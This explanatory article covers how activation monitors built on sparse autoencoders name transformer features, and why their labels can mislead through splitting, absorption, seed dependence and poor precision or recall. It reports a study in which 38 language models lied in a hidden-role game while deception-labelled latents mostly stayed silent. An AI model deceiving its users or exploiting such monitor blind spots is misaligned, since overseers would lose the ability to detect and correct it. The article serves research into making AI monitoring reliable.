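# How reliably live monitors can name the internal features of transformers

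## How a monitor reads and names a transformer's internal features

An activation monitor is a program that reads the numbers inside a language model while the model generates text, and labels what it finds with a name such as "deception" or "personal data". Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard instead classify the text of a prompt or a response. Because an activation monitor reads the model that is doing the writing, it can raise an alarm partway through a sentence, and in principle it can detect things that the text does not show. Some companies already use activation monitors. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) reviews several earlier systems, including a detector that the Japanese company Rakuten uses in production to flag personal data token by token.

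Many monitors get their feature names from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the transformer's internal state into many parts, each with a short English label. An operator who sees an alarm for "deception" is relying on the autoencoder to have split the state sensibly, on the label to be accurate, and on an assumption about what the transformer does with that part.

### Activations and the residual stream

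A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer uses the vector it receives to compute another, then adds the two together. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is that token's activation at that layer. An activation has 1,152 numbers in Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and 2,560 in the 4B version.

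The model predicts each token from the ones before it, so an activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones. A monitor can therefore read the activation as soon as the token appears. The activation is also the same whether the model read the token in a prompt (prefill) or has just written it (decode), provided the preceding text is the same. Mallagundla and Patel build on this by training small detectors on finished conversations, which the model reads in a single pass, with each stretch of text labeled by topic. They then run the detectors unchanged on text that the model is generating.

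### Superposition

A typical neuron (a single unit of the network) responds to several unrelated things, so a monitor usually can't read an activation by finding a meaning for each number in it. Early on, researchers looked for a neuron that fired whenever the model was dealing with cats but found none, according to a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines roughly as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In the smallest example, a network uses a single number, h, to represent two features, "the text is in French" and "the text mentions a dog". The network adds 1 to h for French and subtracts 1 for a dog, so a positive h means French, a negative h means a dog, and zero means neither. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because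 they cancel and h is zero. If each feature occurs independently in one text out of a hundred, both occur together in one text out of ten thousand. A reader that takes the positive part of h for French and the negative part for dogs then recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. A linear reader, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another, recovers at most half, however rare the features are.

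Three features can fit into two dimensions if each is represented by an arrow of length 1 and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, measuring the activation along the three arrows gives 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative readings to zero gives the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. If all three features are present with equal strength, the arrows sum to zero, so no method of reading the activation can distinguish this state from one in which no feature is present.

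A network can store many features in few dimensions as long as most of them are absent most of the time, though the features occasionally interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron with several meanings does not prove superposition. Two features can lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons, and then both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. In either case, single neurons are poor units, and a monitor should look for directions in the space of activations instead.

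### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find those directions without anyone telling it which features exist. Researchers collect a large number of activations from a model, leave the model itself alone, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a learned dictionary. In the standard form, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) set out in *Jumping Ahead*, an activation x goes through two steps:

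    z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
    x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and sets every negative result to zero (that is all ReLU does). The outcome z is a much longer list than x, and most of it is zero. Each entry of z is a latent. The second step, the decoder, gives every latent a direction in activation space, scales the direction by the latent's value and adds everything up into x̂, the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

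    L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S on using many latents, weighted by λ.

Designs differ in how they keep z sparse:

- An L1 penalty adds up the sizes of all latent values, which pushes unneeded latents to zero but also shrinks the needed ones.
- TopK keeps the k largest values on each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty.
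- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes any value below it and passes any value above it unchanged, with a penalty on the number of active latents.

If the three arrows in the plane serve as both encoder and decoder, with no offsets, an activation made of the first feature at strength 2 gives z = (2, 0, 0) and a perfect reconstruction. If the second feature is added at the same strength, the encoder returns (1, 1, 0). These are the right two features, but each is at half its true strength because the two arrows point partly against each other. A monitor with a threshold of 1.5 would detect the first feature when it appears alone but miss both features when they appear together.

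A feature is a property of the text, or of the model's state, that the model represents. A latent is a dictionary entry learned because it helps reconstruct activations from only a few entries. Many papers call latents "features" too, but the training loss doesn't measure meaning, so researchers have to test whether a given latent captures a given feature.

An SAE's width is the number of latents in its dictionary, and its active budget, written k or L0, is the number active on one token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.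 A wider dictionary tends to replace one broad latent with several narrower ones (feature splitting), so the list of available names depends on the width. Width can also overstate how many latents are in use. About 65% of the latents in Anthropic's largest SAE never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. The share was 7% at OpenAI, where the researchers took measures against such dead latents.

Latents are easier to read than neurons. When Templeton and colleagues looked through 50 of each by hand, the neurons were much more likely to respond in unrelated contexts. A search through neurons would also have missed most of the latents they sampled from their smallest SAE, since for 82% of them, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated above 0.3 with the latent.

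The reconstruction is incomplete, though. Anthropic's SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. No latent represents the difference between x and x̂, so a monitor that reads only latents cannot report it.

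### One token on its way to the screen

When the model processes the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the monitor copies the token's activation at the chosen layer. The encoder turns the activation into 34 million values, nearly all of them zero. In the SAE of Templeton and colleagues, the strongest latent on this token is for the Golden Gate Bridge. The next four are for the word "bridge" in several languages, words in phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

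The monitor compares the latents on its watch list with their thresholds. If the value of the first latent is high enough, the monitor looks up its label and displays "Golden Gate Bridge". The label was written before the conversation, usually by a language model that had read examples of text on which the latent fired. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains this procedure. The operator sees one of a couple of hundred possible names, and somebody chose the latents and their thresholds beforehand.

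The threshold matters because a latent's name fits its strong firings better than its weak ones. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate how well about a thousand firings of each of a few latents fitted the latent's proposed meaning. Strong firings nearly always fitted, but the bridge latent also responded faintly to other San Francisco landmarks, and a latent for transport infrastructure responded faintly to mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through. The researchers had picked these latents because they were easy to interpret, so an average latent probably does worse.

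Some monitors add another stage. Mallagundla and Patel take 150 latents from each of ten layers and feed the 1,500 values for each token into a small network that classifies them into one of seven business topics. The displayed name comes from the examples they used to train that network, which doesn't use the latents' own labels.

### Four claims in one report

"Deception feature active" looks like a single statement. It contains four:

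1. The latent fired on this token.
2. The latent fires on one recognisable kind of text.
3. The label describes that kind of text.
4. The model is using the information.

Only the firing of a latent is beyond dispute, because it is calculated directly. A latent can fire without representing any one thing. The post on Astral Codex Ten mentions a feature that researchers took to mean "God" and that might fire on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring passages, and even on text with no visible connection to religion.

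A latent can also be perfectly consistent and still have the wrong label. Gao and colleagues recall an example from earlier work, a unit that fired at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" got a high score, although the unit did not fire on most uses of the word. A common cause of such errors is looking only at text on which a latent fires. In this case all of that text contains "stop", and the reader never sees the sentences where the word appears but the unit does not fire. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, therefore rate a label as weakly supported when it rests only on selected activating examples. They ask for correct predictions on unseen text, preferably including examples that resemble the concept but don't belong to it.

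An operator can't tell from even an accurate label how the model is using the information. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which the model completes with "Sacramento". They then removed latents one at a time to see which ones the answer depended on. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effect. The latent for California, which the answer needed, ranked 97th by activity. An operator who read only the labels of the most active latents would have learned accurate facts about the text but seen very little of the model's reasoning.

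The gap is wider for deception, because a model can represent lying for many reasons, such as reading a novel about a swindler or explaining to a user how a fraud works. Templeton and colleagues found several latents related to deception and manipulation, but warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a small study, shows the opposite error. The researchers placed language models in a party game at the point where a hidden faction leader must either admit its role and probably lose, or lie and possibly win. All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers then examined latents from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, whose automatic labels mentioned deceit. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate in most of the lies,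 and only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", activated reliably. In another model, Llama 3.3 70B, turning deception-labelled latents up or down did not stop the lying, although doing the same to a latent for bananas kept bananas out of its answers.

DeLeeuw and colleagues suspect either that the labels are poor or that no single latent captures this kind of deception. They call their findings preliminary, and some models played only two rounds. A simpler explanation is that the labels may accurately describe text *about* betrayal, so the alarm would miss a lie in the game, which is a bland sentence claiming membership of the other party.

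### Precision and recall

Two numbers measure how far an alarm can be trusted. Precision is the share of firings that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases on which the monitor fires. Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor fires | 60 | 20 |
| Monitor stays silent | 40 | 9,880 |

The monitor fires 80 times and is right 60 times, a precision of 75%. It catches 60 of the 100 deceptive responses, a recall of 60%. Accuracy is a bad guide here, because this monitor gives the right verdict on 99.4% of responses and a monitor that never fired would be right on 99%. Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall.

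Precision also depends on what else the text contains. When Mallagundla and Patel inserted jokes and small talk into responses, one of their detectors had to assign these passages to one of its seven topics because it had no "none of these" option. Its precision on general news fell from 84% to 61%, even though the inserted passages were excluded from the score.

The literature also uses precision and recall in a second way that is easy to confuse with the first. Gao and colleagues score an *explanation* by how well it predicts when a latent fires. For one latent, a simple word pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. The latent nearly always fired where the pattern occurred, but over two fifths of its firings were outside the pattern. For an operator who uses the latent to detect the pattern, the two figures swap. The latent would find nearly every instance, but only a little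 over half of its alarms would be correct. A monitor labeled "stop" would have the opposite problem, because it would seldom be wrong when it fired but would miss most of the cases.

### Monitors without labelled latents

The two main alternatives are probes and verbalizers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from examples with and without a chosen concept. They name the concept before training the probe, but the probe may fail in contexts that the examples did not cover. A verbalizer is a language model trained to take an activation as input and describe it in whole sentences, so it does not need a fixed list of labels.

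## How features split as the dictionary grows

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) described feature splitting in SAEs trained on a one-layer transformer. The SAEs ranged in width from 512 latents, the number of neurons in the layer, to more than 131,000. One latent in a narrow dictionary fired on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a wider dictionary, three latents replaced it, with one firing on the digits in such strings, another on the letters, and the third on strings that encode plain ASCII text. A latent for mathematical writing in general likewise gave way to latents for particular branches of mathematics.

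Templeton and colleagues saw the same thing in their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionary with 1 million latents had one for San Francisco, the one with 4 million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven. In the largest dictionary, the neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge latent include latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other places in the city.

Wider dictionaries also cover new topics. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, but the researchers found no counterpart in the same region of the smallest one, where the nearest latents were unrelated to earthquakes. Whether a topic has its own latent depends largely on how often it comes up in the training text. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency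 was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. The largest dictionary had about 12 million latents in use. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion latents in use to have an even chance.

Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list all of them. The information may still be in the reconstruction, because several latents can specify a concept together. Templeton and colleagues give the example of one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. Together these would pick out New York City, but a monitor that searches for the label "New York City" would find nothing.

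### Why splitting lowers the loss

A small example shows why training produces narrow latents. Suppose a model represents "dog" by a direction p, "labrador" by c₁ and "poodle" by c₂, all perpendicular to each other and of length 1. Text about labradors gives the activation p + c₁, and text about poodles gives p + c₂. The two kinds of text are equally common. The SAE has no offset, because the same offset would also have to suit all the text without dogs.

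With only one latent, the best direction is along 2p + c₁ + c₂. The latent then reconstructs every input as p + ½c₁ + ½c₂, midway between the two breeds. For a labrador, the true activation differs from this by ½c₁ − ½c₂, so the squared error is ¼ + ¼ = 0.5, and it is the same for a poodle. With two latents, one along p + c₁ and one along p + c₂, the error is zero and still only one latent fires on each input.

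A person might instead choose three latents, one for "dog" and one for each breed. This also removes the error, but two latents must fire each time. The table compares the three dictionaries. The last column is the sum of the latent values, which an L1 penalty is proportional to when every decoder direction has length 1.

| Dictionary | Latents | Active per input | Squared error | Sum of values |
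|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average dog | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| Labrador and poodle, each including "dog" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Dog, plus a latent for each breed | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |

The pair of narrow latents is sparser than the third dictionary and has lower error than the first. Its sum of values is a little higher than that of the single latent, but its total loss is lower whenever the penalty is weak enough for the latents to fire. This is because a latent pointing straight at an input reconstructs more of it, for the same value, than a latent pointing in any other direction. The dictionary with the lowest loss therefore has no latent that means "dog", and a monitor that watched only one of the two narrow latents would miss half of the text about dogs.

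Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a general condition that covers this case. In a dictionary with the lowest achievable loss, no latent is active only when some other latent is active. The full condition is that, on the inputs where a given latent is inactive, the other latents must still vary over a wide enough range, which depends on the angles between the latents' directions. A "labrador" latent beside a "dog" latent fails this condition because "labrador" doesn't vary when "dog" is inactive; it is always inactive too. The pair could meet the condition only if their directions coincided, which would make them a single latent.

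An SAE can easily represent categories that exclude each other, such as mammals and fish, and features that occur independently. It can represent a hierarchy only by turning it into exclusive categories. In splitting, the SAE gives each breed of an animal its own latent and drops the general one. In feature absorption, it keeps the general latent, but that latent doesn't fire where a more specific one does.

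Splitting therefore reveals little about the transformer. A model may well store "dog" separately from the breed, but an SAE trained on its activations would still tend to merge the two. Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model. None of the roughly 14 million pairs of its 3,700 latents broke the condition on the kind of text used in training. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on program code, so the test was capable of failing. However, the theory describes an ideal dictionary rather than any particular encoder, and a dictionary can meet the condition without being optimal.

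Splitting can lower the loss even where there is no finer structure to find. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data made up of two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The data have two true features, one for membership of each cloud. Yet a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for every penalty weight up to about 7. So a list of many narrow latents, even a tidy one, is weak evidence that the model makes the same distinctions.

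An SAE can also assign many latents to a direction that has little effect on the model's output. In another study that Shi and colleagues discuss, Braun and colleagues (2024) looked at the direction along which activations varied most at one point in a network. Disturbing the activations along that direction affected the output only at the first token of the text. An ordinary SAE had assigned 593 latents to the direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the network's output, instead of its activations, used two.

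### Moving latents between dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that a wide enough SAE might find the model's "true features". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). If SAEs were converging on a canonical set, a wider dictionary would add the missing members and leave the existing ones unchanged.

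Leask and colleagues invented SAE stitching to compare dictionaries. It moves latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one trained on the same activations. A moved latent keeps its encoder and decoder, so it fires exactly when it did before and adds its contribution to the narrow SAE's reconstruction. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent added information that the narrow SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the narrow SAE already had something similar, and they call it a reconstruction latent.

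The dog example shows why adding a latent can increase the error. If a dictionary has both the average-dog latent and the "labrador" latent, both fire on text about labradors and the reconstruction contains "dog" twice. The squared error on that text rises from 0.5, with the average-dog latent alone, to 1.5. Replacing the average-dog latent with a latent for each of the two breeds fixes this.

Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so the researchers used cosine similarity instead, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for perpendicular ones. In SAEs for GPT-2 small, a latent whose similarity to every latent in the narrow SAE was below 0.7 usually reduced the error, so they counted it as novel. The cut-off was 0.4 for two of the Gemma Scope SAEs. The average dog and the labrador have a similarity of 0.87, so under this rule the labrador correctly counts as a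 refinement of the average dog.

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 produced 657 novel latents. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to the closest latents in the narrow SAE was only about 0.3. The narrow SAE's error was also noticeably higher on text where this latent fired. Adding all the novel latents to the narrow SAE cut its error by almost 10%. Since the wider SAE's error was about 18% lower than the narrow SAE's, roughly half of the improvement came from new information and the rest from refining information the narrow SAE already captured.

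The researchers repeated the procedure to move step by step from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288. At each step, they first added the novel latents, which raised the number of latents active per token. They then swapped groups of related latents for their counterparts in the wider SAE, which lowered the number again. The narrow SAEs were therefore incomplete, but the wide ones had also replaced many of the old latents.

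Latents in the eight SAEs also become more specific as the dictionary grows. The width grew by a factor of 128, but the average number of latents active per token rose only from 35 to 44. The average latent therefore fires on about one token in 22 in the narrowest dictionary and about one in 2,200 in the widest. A description that suited a typical latent in the narrowest dictionary would be far too broad for one in the widest.

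### Latents made of other latents

Some of the reconstruction latents closely resembled several latents in the narrow SAE, which simple splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate the alternative with coloured shapes. A dictionary with three latents for colours and three for shapes needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for every combination, needs only one. The nine-latent dictionary is sparser even if colour and shape are completely independent, so a wide SAE may have a latent for "blue square" and none for "blue".

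Leask and colleagues broke the latents of a wide dictionary into parts using a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, and rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary from about four of them on average. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The latent for rugby broke down into sports, sports leagues, Ireland, and words that start with R. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

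The researchers checked whether these parts make sense beyond a few good examples. They gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the latent's own description from a list of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from such an SAE, the meta-SAE worked almost as well. So a wide dictionary seems to consist partly of combinations of the entries in a narrow one.

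Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width gives a canonical list of features, because narrow SAEs miss some features and the latents of wide SAEs can be broken down further. However, they studied only two language models, and all their dictionaries were narrower than Anthropic's.

There are two further reasons to doubt the evidence that latents have parts. The meta-SAE accounted for 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of each latent is missing from its list of parts. Shi and colleagues also point out that the meta-SAE rebuilds only the SAE's decoder weights. Nobody tested whether the model itself assembles Einstein from a scientist, a German and a capital E, or has a separate representation of Einstein that lies near the sum of the others. The case against SAEs as a source of canonical units is therefore stronger than any case that such units don't exist. Leask and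 colleagues say they are uncertain whether such units exist.

### Whether splitting ends

In theory, splitting can go on until every input has its own latent. Dorrell argues that when two latents fire on an input, a single latent pointing straight at that input can rebuild it equally well with a lower L1 penalty, just as the sum of values in the dog example fell from 2.00 to 1.41. With unlimited width, every input can have such a latent. One of the best possible dictionaries is therefore a list of the training data, and its labels would be no more general than the examples.

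Far fewer latents can be enough when the data have a simple shape. All inputs that lie in the same direction from the SAE's offset can share one latent, which takes a larger value for inputs farther away. Dorrell trained an SAE with 30 latents on points arranged as a cross in a plane, and only four latents ever fired, one for each arm. Inputs very close to the offset need no latent, and a stronger penalty widens this region. Splitting therefore eventually stops if the activations lie along a limited number of directions.

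Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, looked for such an end in a case where they knew roughly how much there was to find. They trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks. In each task, the network must output whether the number of ones among four particular bits is odd or even. They trained SAEs on the hidden neurons, with widths from half to 16 times the number of neurons.

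They did not simply count latents, because a latent that hardly ever fires would count as much as one in constant use. They took each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation and calculated an effective number of features:

    F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one latent has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, F is about 1.2. If a highly active latent splits into two equally active ones, F rises.

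With an L1 penalty weight of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01, it kept rising over the whole range of widths. A weight of 10 suppressed the features entirely. Bereska and colleagues interpret the plateau as a sign that the SAE has captured the network's own structure. They interpret the continued growth as arbitrary subdivision, and compare it to the way a coastline's measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter.

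The plateau shows that splitting can stop, but only with a suitable penalty. The researchers could recognise the suitable range because the task limits how many features are meaningful. No such limit is known for a language model, so if the count levels off there, the SAE may have found all the meaningful features, or the penalty may be suppressing finer distinctions. Bereska and colleagues advise using their measure to compare networks under identical settings, since the absolute count changes with the dictionary.

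Some features have no natural set of parts at which splitting would stop. The day of the week is one example, if the model represents it as a point on a circle. A circle is a simple manifold, a continuous curve or surface of possible values. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) allows for such cases by treating an activation as a sum of features that may each have several dimensions. In its simplest experiment, SAEs with an L1 penalty learned to reconstruct points on a circle. The latents tiled the circle, and adding more made each one fire on a shorter arc and slightly reduced the total loss.

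Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild every point on the circle perfectly, using at most two at a time. Their values add up to 1.27 on average. With eight evenly spaced latents the average sum is 1.05, with 16 it is 1.01, and it approaches 1 as the number grows. The penalty keeps falling with every added latent, but barely falls after the first few doublings. In a real SAE, latents for rarer features would compete for the same width, so how finely the SAE tiles a manifold depends on whether another tile or another rare feature lowers the loss more.

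Shi and colleagues collect evidence that language models contain such shapes. Engels and colleagues (2025) found circles for days, months and years in GPT-2 small, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs of five designs kept reconstructing curved features better as the researchers allowed more latents, far past the number of dimensions the features occupy. Each latent responded most strongly to one region of the curve and less to neighbouring regions. For the feature that represents years, most of the dictionaries had some latents for particular decades and others for the final digit.

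The interpretation is still unsettled. Shi and colleagues note that a network could produce a similar circle by compressing twelve separate but correlated features, such as the months. In that case, there would be a definite number of latents to find. If the manifolds are real, a label like "the 1980s" describes a stretch of a continuous scale, and where that stretch begins and ends depends on how many other latents cover the same scale.

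### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Two SAEs of the same width can also differ, because training starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. As a control for their stitching experiments, Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal width trained on GPT-2 small from different seeds. For 94% of the latents in one SAE, the other had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

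The matching test is lenient. The average-dog and labrador latents pass it with 0.87, although the first fires on twice as much text. A high share of matches therefore shows that two dictionaries cover the same regions of activation space, but a label written for a latent in one may not fit its match in the other.

Latents that fail to reappear in a new training run may matter less than those that do. Shi and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear. The stable latents carried most of the information that the SAE needed for reconstruction and for preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones mostly fired on rare surface patterns in the text, and each had little effect by itself. Together, though, the unstable latents occupied a limited set of dimensions that did reappear from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude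 that different runs divide the same information among latents differently.

Two dictionaries trained with different random seeds can place their latents differently on the same circle. Eight evenly spaced latents work just as well after a rotation of 20 degrees, so the loss is the same and the random seed determines their positions. A latent centred on Tuesday in one dictionary may be centred between Tuesday and Wednesday in the other. Bhalla and colleagues observed something similar in Llama-3.1-8B, where the directions in different dictionaries agreed weakly overall and more strongly within a single manifold.

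How an SAE is trained also affects its stability. Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained purely to preserve a network's output learned different features from different seeds, while ordinary SAEs were stable in the same experiments. Apparent agreement can also come from how the runs are initialized. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) showed that one design with a reputation for stability always starts from the same initial directions, and that it lost its advantage when they started the runs independently.

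Leask and colleagues argue that there is no need for one correct dictionary, because SAEs can be useful without being canonical. They advise trying several widths on the task at hand, and their tests support this. Across eight sets of examples, they found no consistent relation between a dictionary's width and how accurately a single latent detected known properties of text, such as its language or whether an Amazon review was positive. Shi and colleagues summarise a benchmark in which widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to about 65,000 latents improved the reconstruction and the scores of automatic labels in every design, but made absorption worse in all of them except Matryoshka SAEs, which keep a narrow dictionary nested inside the wide one.

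This defence works for a monitor if somebody has tested the chosen latents on the concept the monitor is meant to detect. It doesn't support a monitor that relies on the labels alone, because a different dictionary width or seed would have produced different labels for the same model.

### What this does to names

A label belongs to one latent in one dictionary. Templeton and colleagues therefore identify each latent by its dictionary and then its entry, so the Golden Gate Bridge latent is number 31,164,353 in the dictionary with 34 million latents. The dictionary with 1 million latents has a single "San Francisco" latent, which splits into eleven in the 34-million dictionary. An operator who switches dictionaries therefore can't carry over the watch list or its thresholds. Even a latent with the same label may fire on a smaller share of the text, so a drop in alarms after the switch isn't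 evidence that the model is doing anything different.

Monitoring a broad concept with a wide dictionary usually requires several latents. Suppose eleven latents each fire on a separate eleventh of the text about San Francisco. An alarm on one of them has a recall of about 9%, however accurate its label is. An alarm that goes off when any of the eleven fires has full recall, but it also has all their false positives. If each latent fires wrongly on one token in 100,000, the group fires wrongly on up to eleven in 100,000. A threshold that gives good precision for a single latent may therefore be too low for the group.

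Finding the whole set is also hard, because a search through the labels for "San Francisco" could miss "Alcatraz". Another way is to compare directions, since latents that split from a common ancestor tend to lie close together. Leask and colleagues group latents into families by linking similar ones across dictionaries of two widths. But the right similarity cut-off differed between GPT-2 and Gemma, and in Llama-3.1-8B cosine similarity failed to separate the latents for colours, days and temperatures. Bhalla and colleagues separated them using statistics on which latents fire together.

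Sometimes the parts have no meaning that a label could describe. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The order in which the two names first appear has only two possible values, but the SAE spread it over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small group of sentences with no visible theme, and the groups hardly overlapped. No description of a single latent would have mentioned the order of the names, so an operator who wanted to monitor it would have needed examples of both orders to find these latents.

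## Why a feature can stay silent when its concept is present

Even if a latent fires only on text that fits its label, it can still miss much of the text that fits. In those cases, an operator who takes its silence to mean that the concept is absent will be wrong. One cause is the training loss, which favors switching off a general latent wherever a more specific one can replace it. Another is the rule that decides which latents count as active, because a change of wording can push a weakly active latent below the cut-off.

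### How training switches a latent off

In the earlier example, every text about a dog named a labrador or a poodle, so the best dictionary had no latent for dogs in general. Suppose instead that 70% of texts about dogs name no breed and the other 30% are about labradors. "Dog" is again a direction p and "labrador" a direction c, perpendicular to each other and of length 1. The activation is p for texts that name no breed and p + c for texts about labradors. A "dog" latent is now useful, because it can represent the activation for most of the texts by itself.

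A person would choose one latent for p and another for c. Both fire on text about labradors with a value of 1, so the values add up to 2. The SAE can do better by pointing the second latent along p + c. This latent can rebuild the labrador text exactly by itself, with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The "dog" latent must then stay silent, or the reconstruction would contain "dog" twice. The encoder silences it by subtracting c, so that its row of weights becomes p − c:

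    on p:        (p − c) · p = 1
    on p + c:    (p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0

Both dictionaries rebuild every text perfectly, but the second is sparser:

| Dictionary | Sum of values on p | Sum of values on p + c | Average sum | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" and "labrador" separate | 1 | 2 | 1.30 | 1.3 |
| "Dog" included in the labrador latent | 1 | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.0 |

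The "dog" latent now has a precision of 100%, since it fires only on text about dogs, but a recall of 70%. Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't help, because the latent's value on labradors is exactly zero. Checking the label against the text on which the latent fires doesn't expose the gap either, because all of that text is about dogs.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, called this failure "feature absorption" and proved that the loss falls steadily from the first dictionary to the second. They move a fraction δ of the parent feature into the child's latent, so that the parent's encoder row is p − δc and the child's decoder direction is c + δp. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ between 0 and 1, but the sum of the latents' values on the input p + c is 2 − δ, which falls as δ rises. Gradient descent therefore pushes δ towards 1.

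Their sum falls as far as 1 because the child's decoder direction grows longer than 1. Many SAEs prevent this, since, as Dorrell notes, an SAE could otherwise reduce its penalty just by making its values smaller and its directions longer. With every direction held at length 1, the sum on p + c is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls at every step, but only from 2 to 1.41.

Chanin and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained SAEs on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another that was present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature stopped firing whenever both were present, which reduced its recall to 80%. An SAE with a fixed number of active latents and no L1 penalty also showed absorption, because silencing one latent lets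 another fire.

Features in a real model vary in strength, which can make absorption partial. In a run where the parent's strength varied, its latent fired at 1.00 when the parent occurred alone at full strength. With the child also present, the latent fired at 0.22, and it dropped to zero if the parent's strength fell to 0.75. Absorption can also happen when the child sometimes occurs without the parent. When it did so 5% of the time, the parent's latent still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs with both. A lower threshold would catch some of these weak firings, but weak firings tend to fit a latent's label less well.

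### First letters as a test

To measure absorption in a language model, researchers need a concept whose presence they can check on every token, so Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. For each letter, they trained a probe on 80% of the words and kept the rest for testing. They then compared the probe with the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

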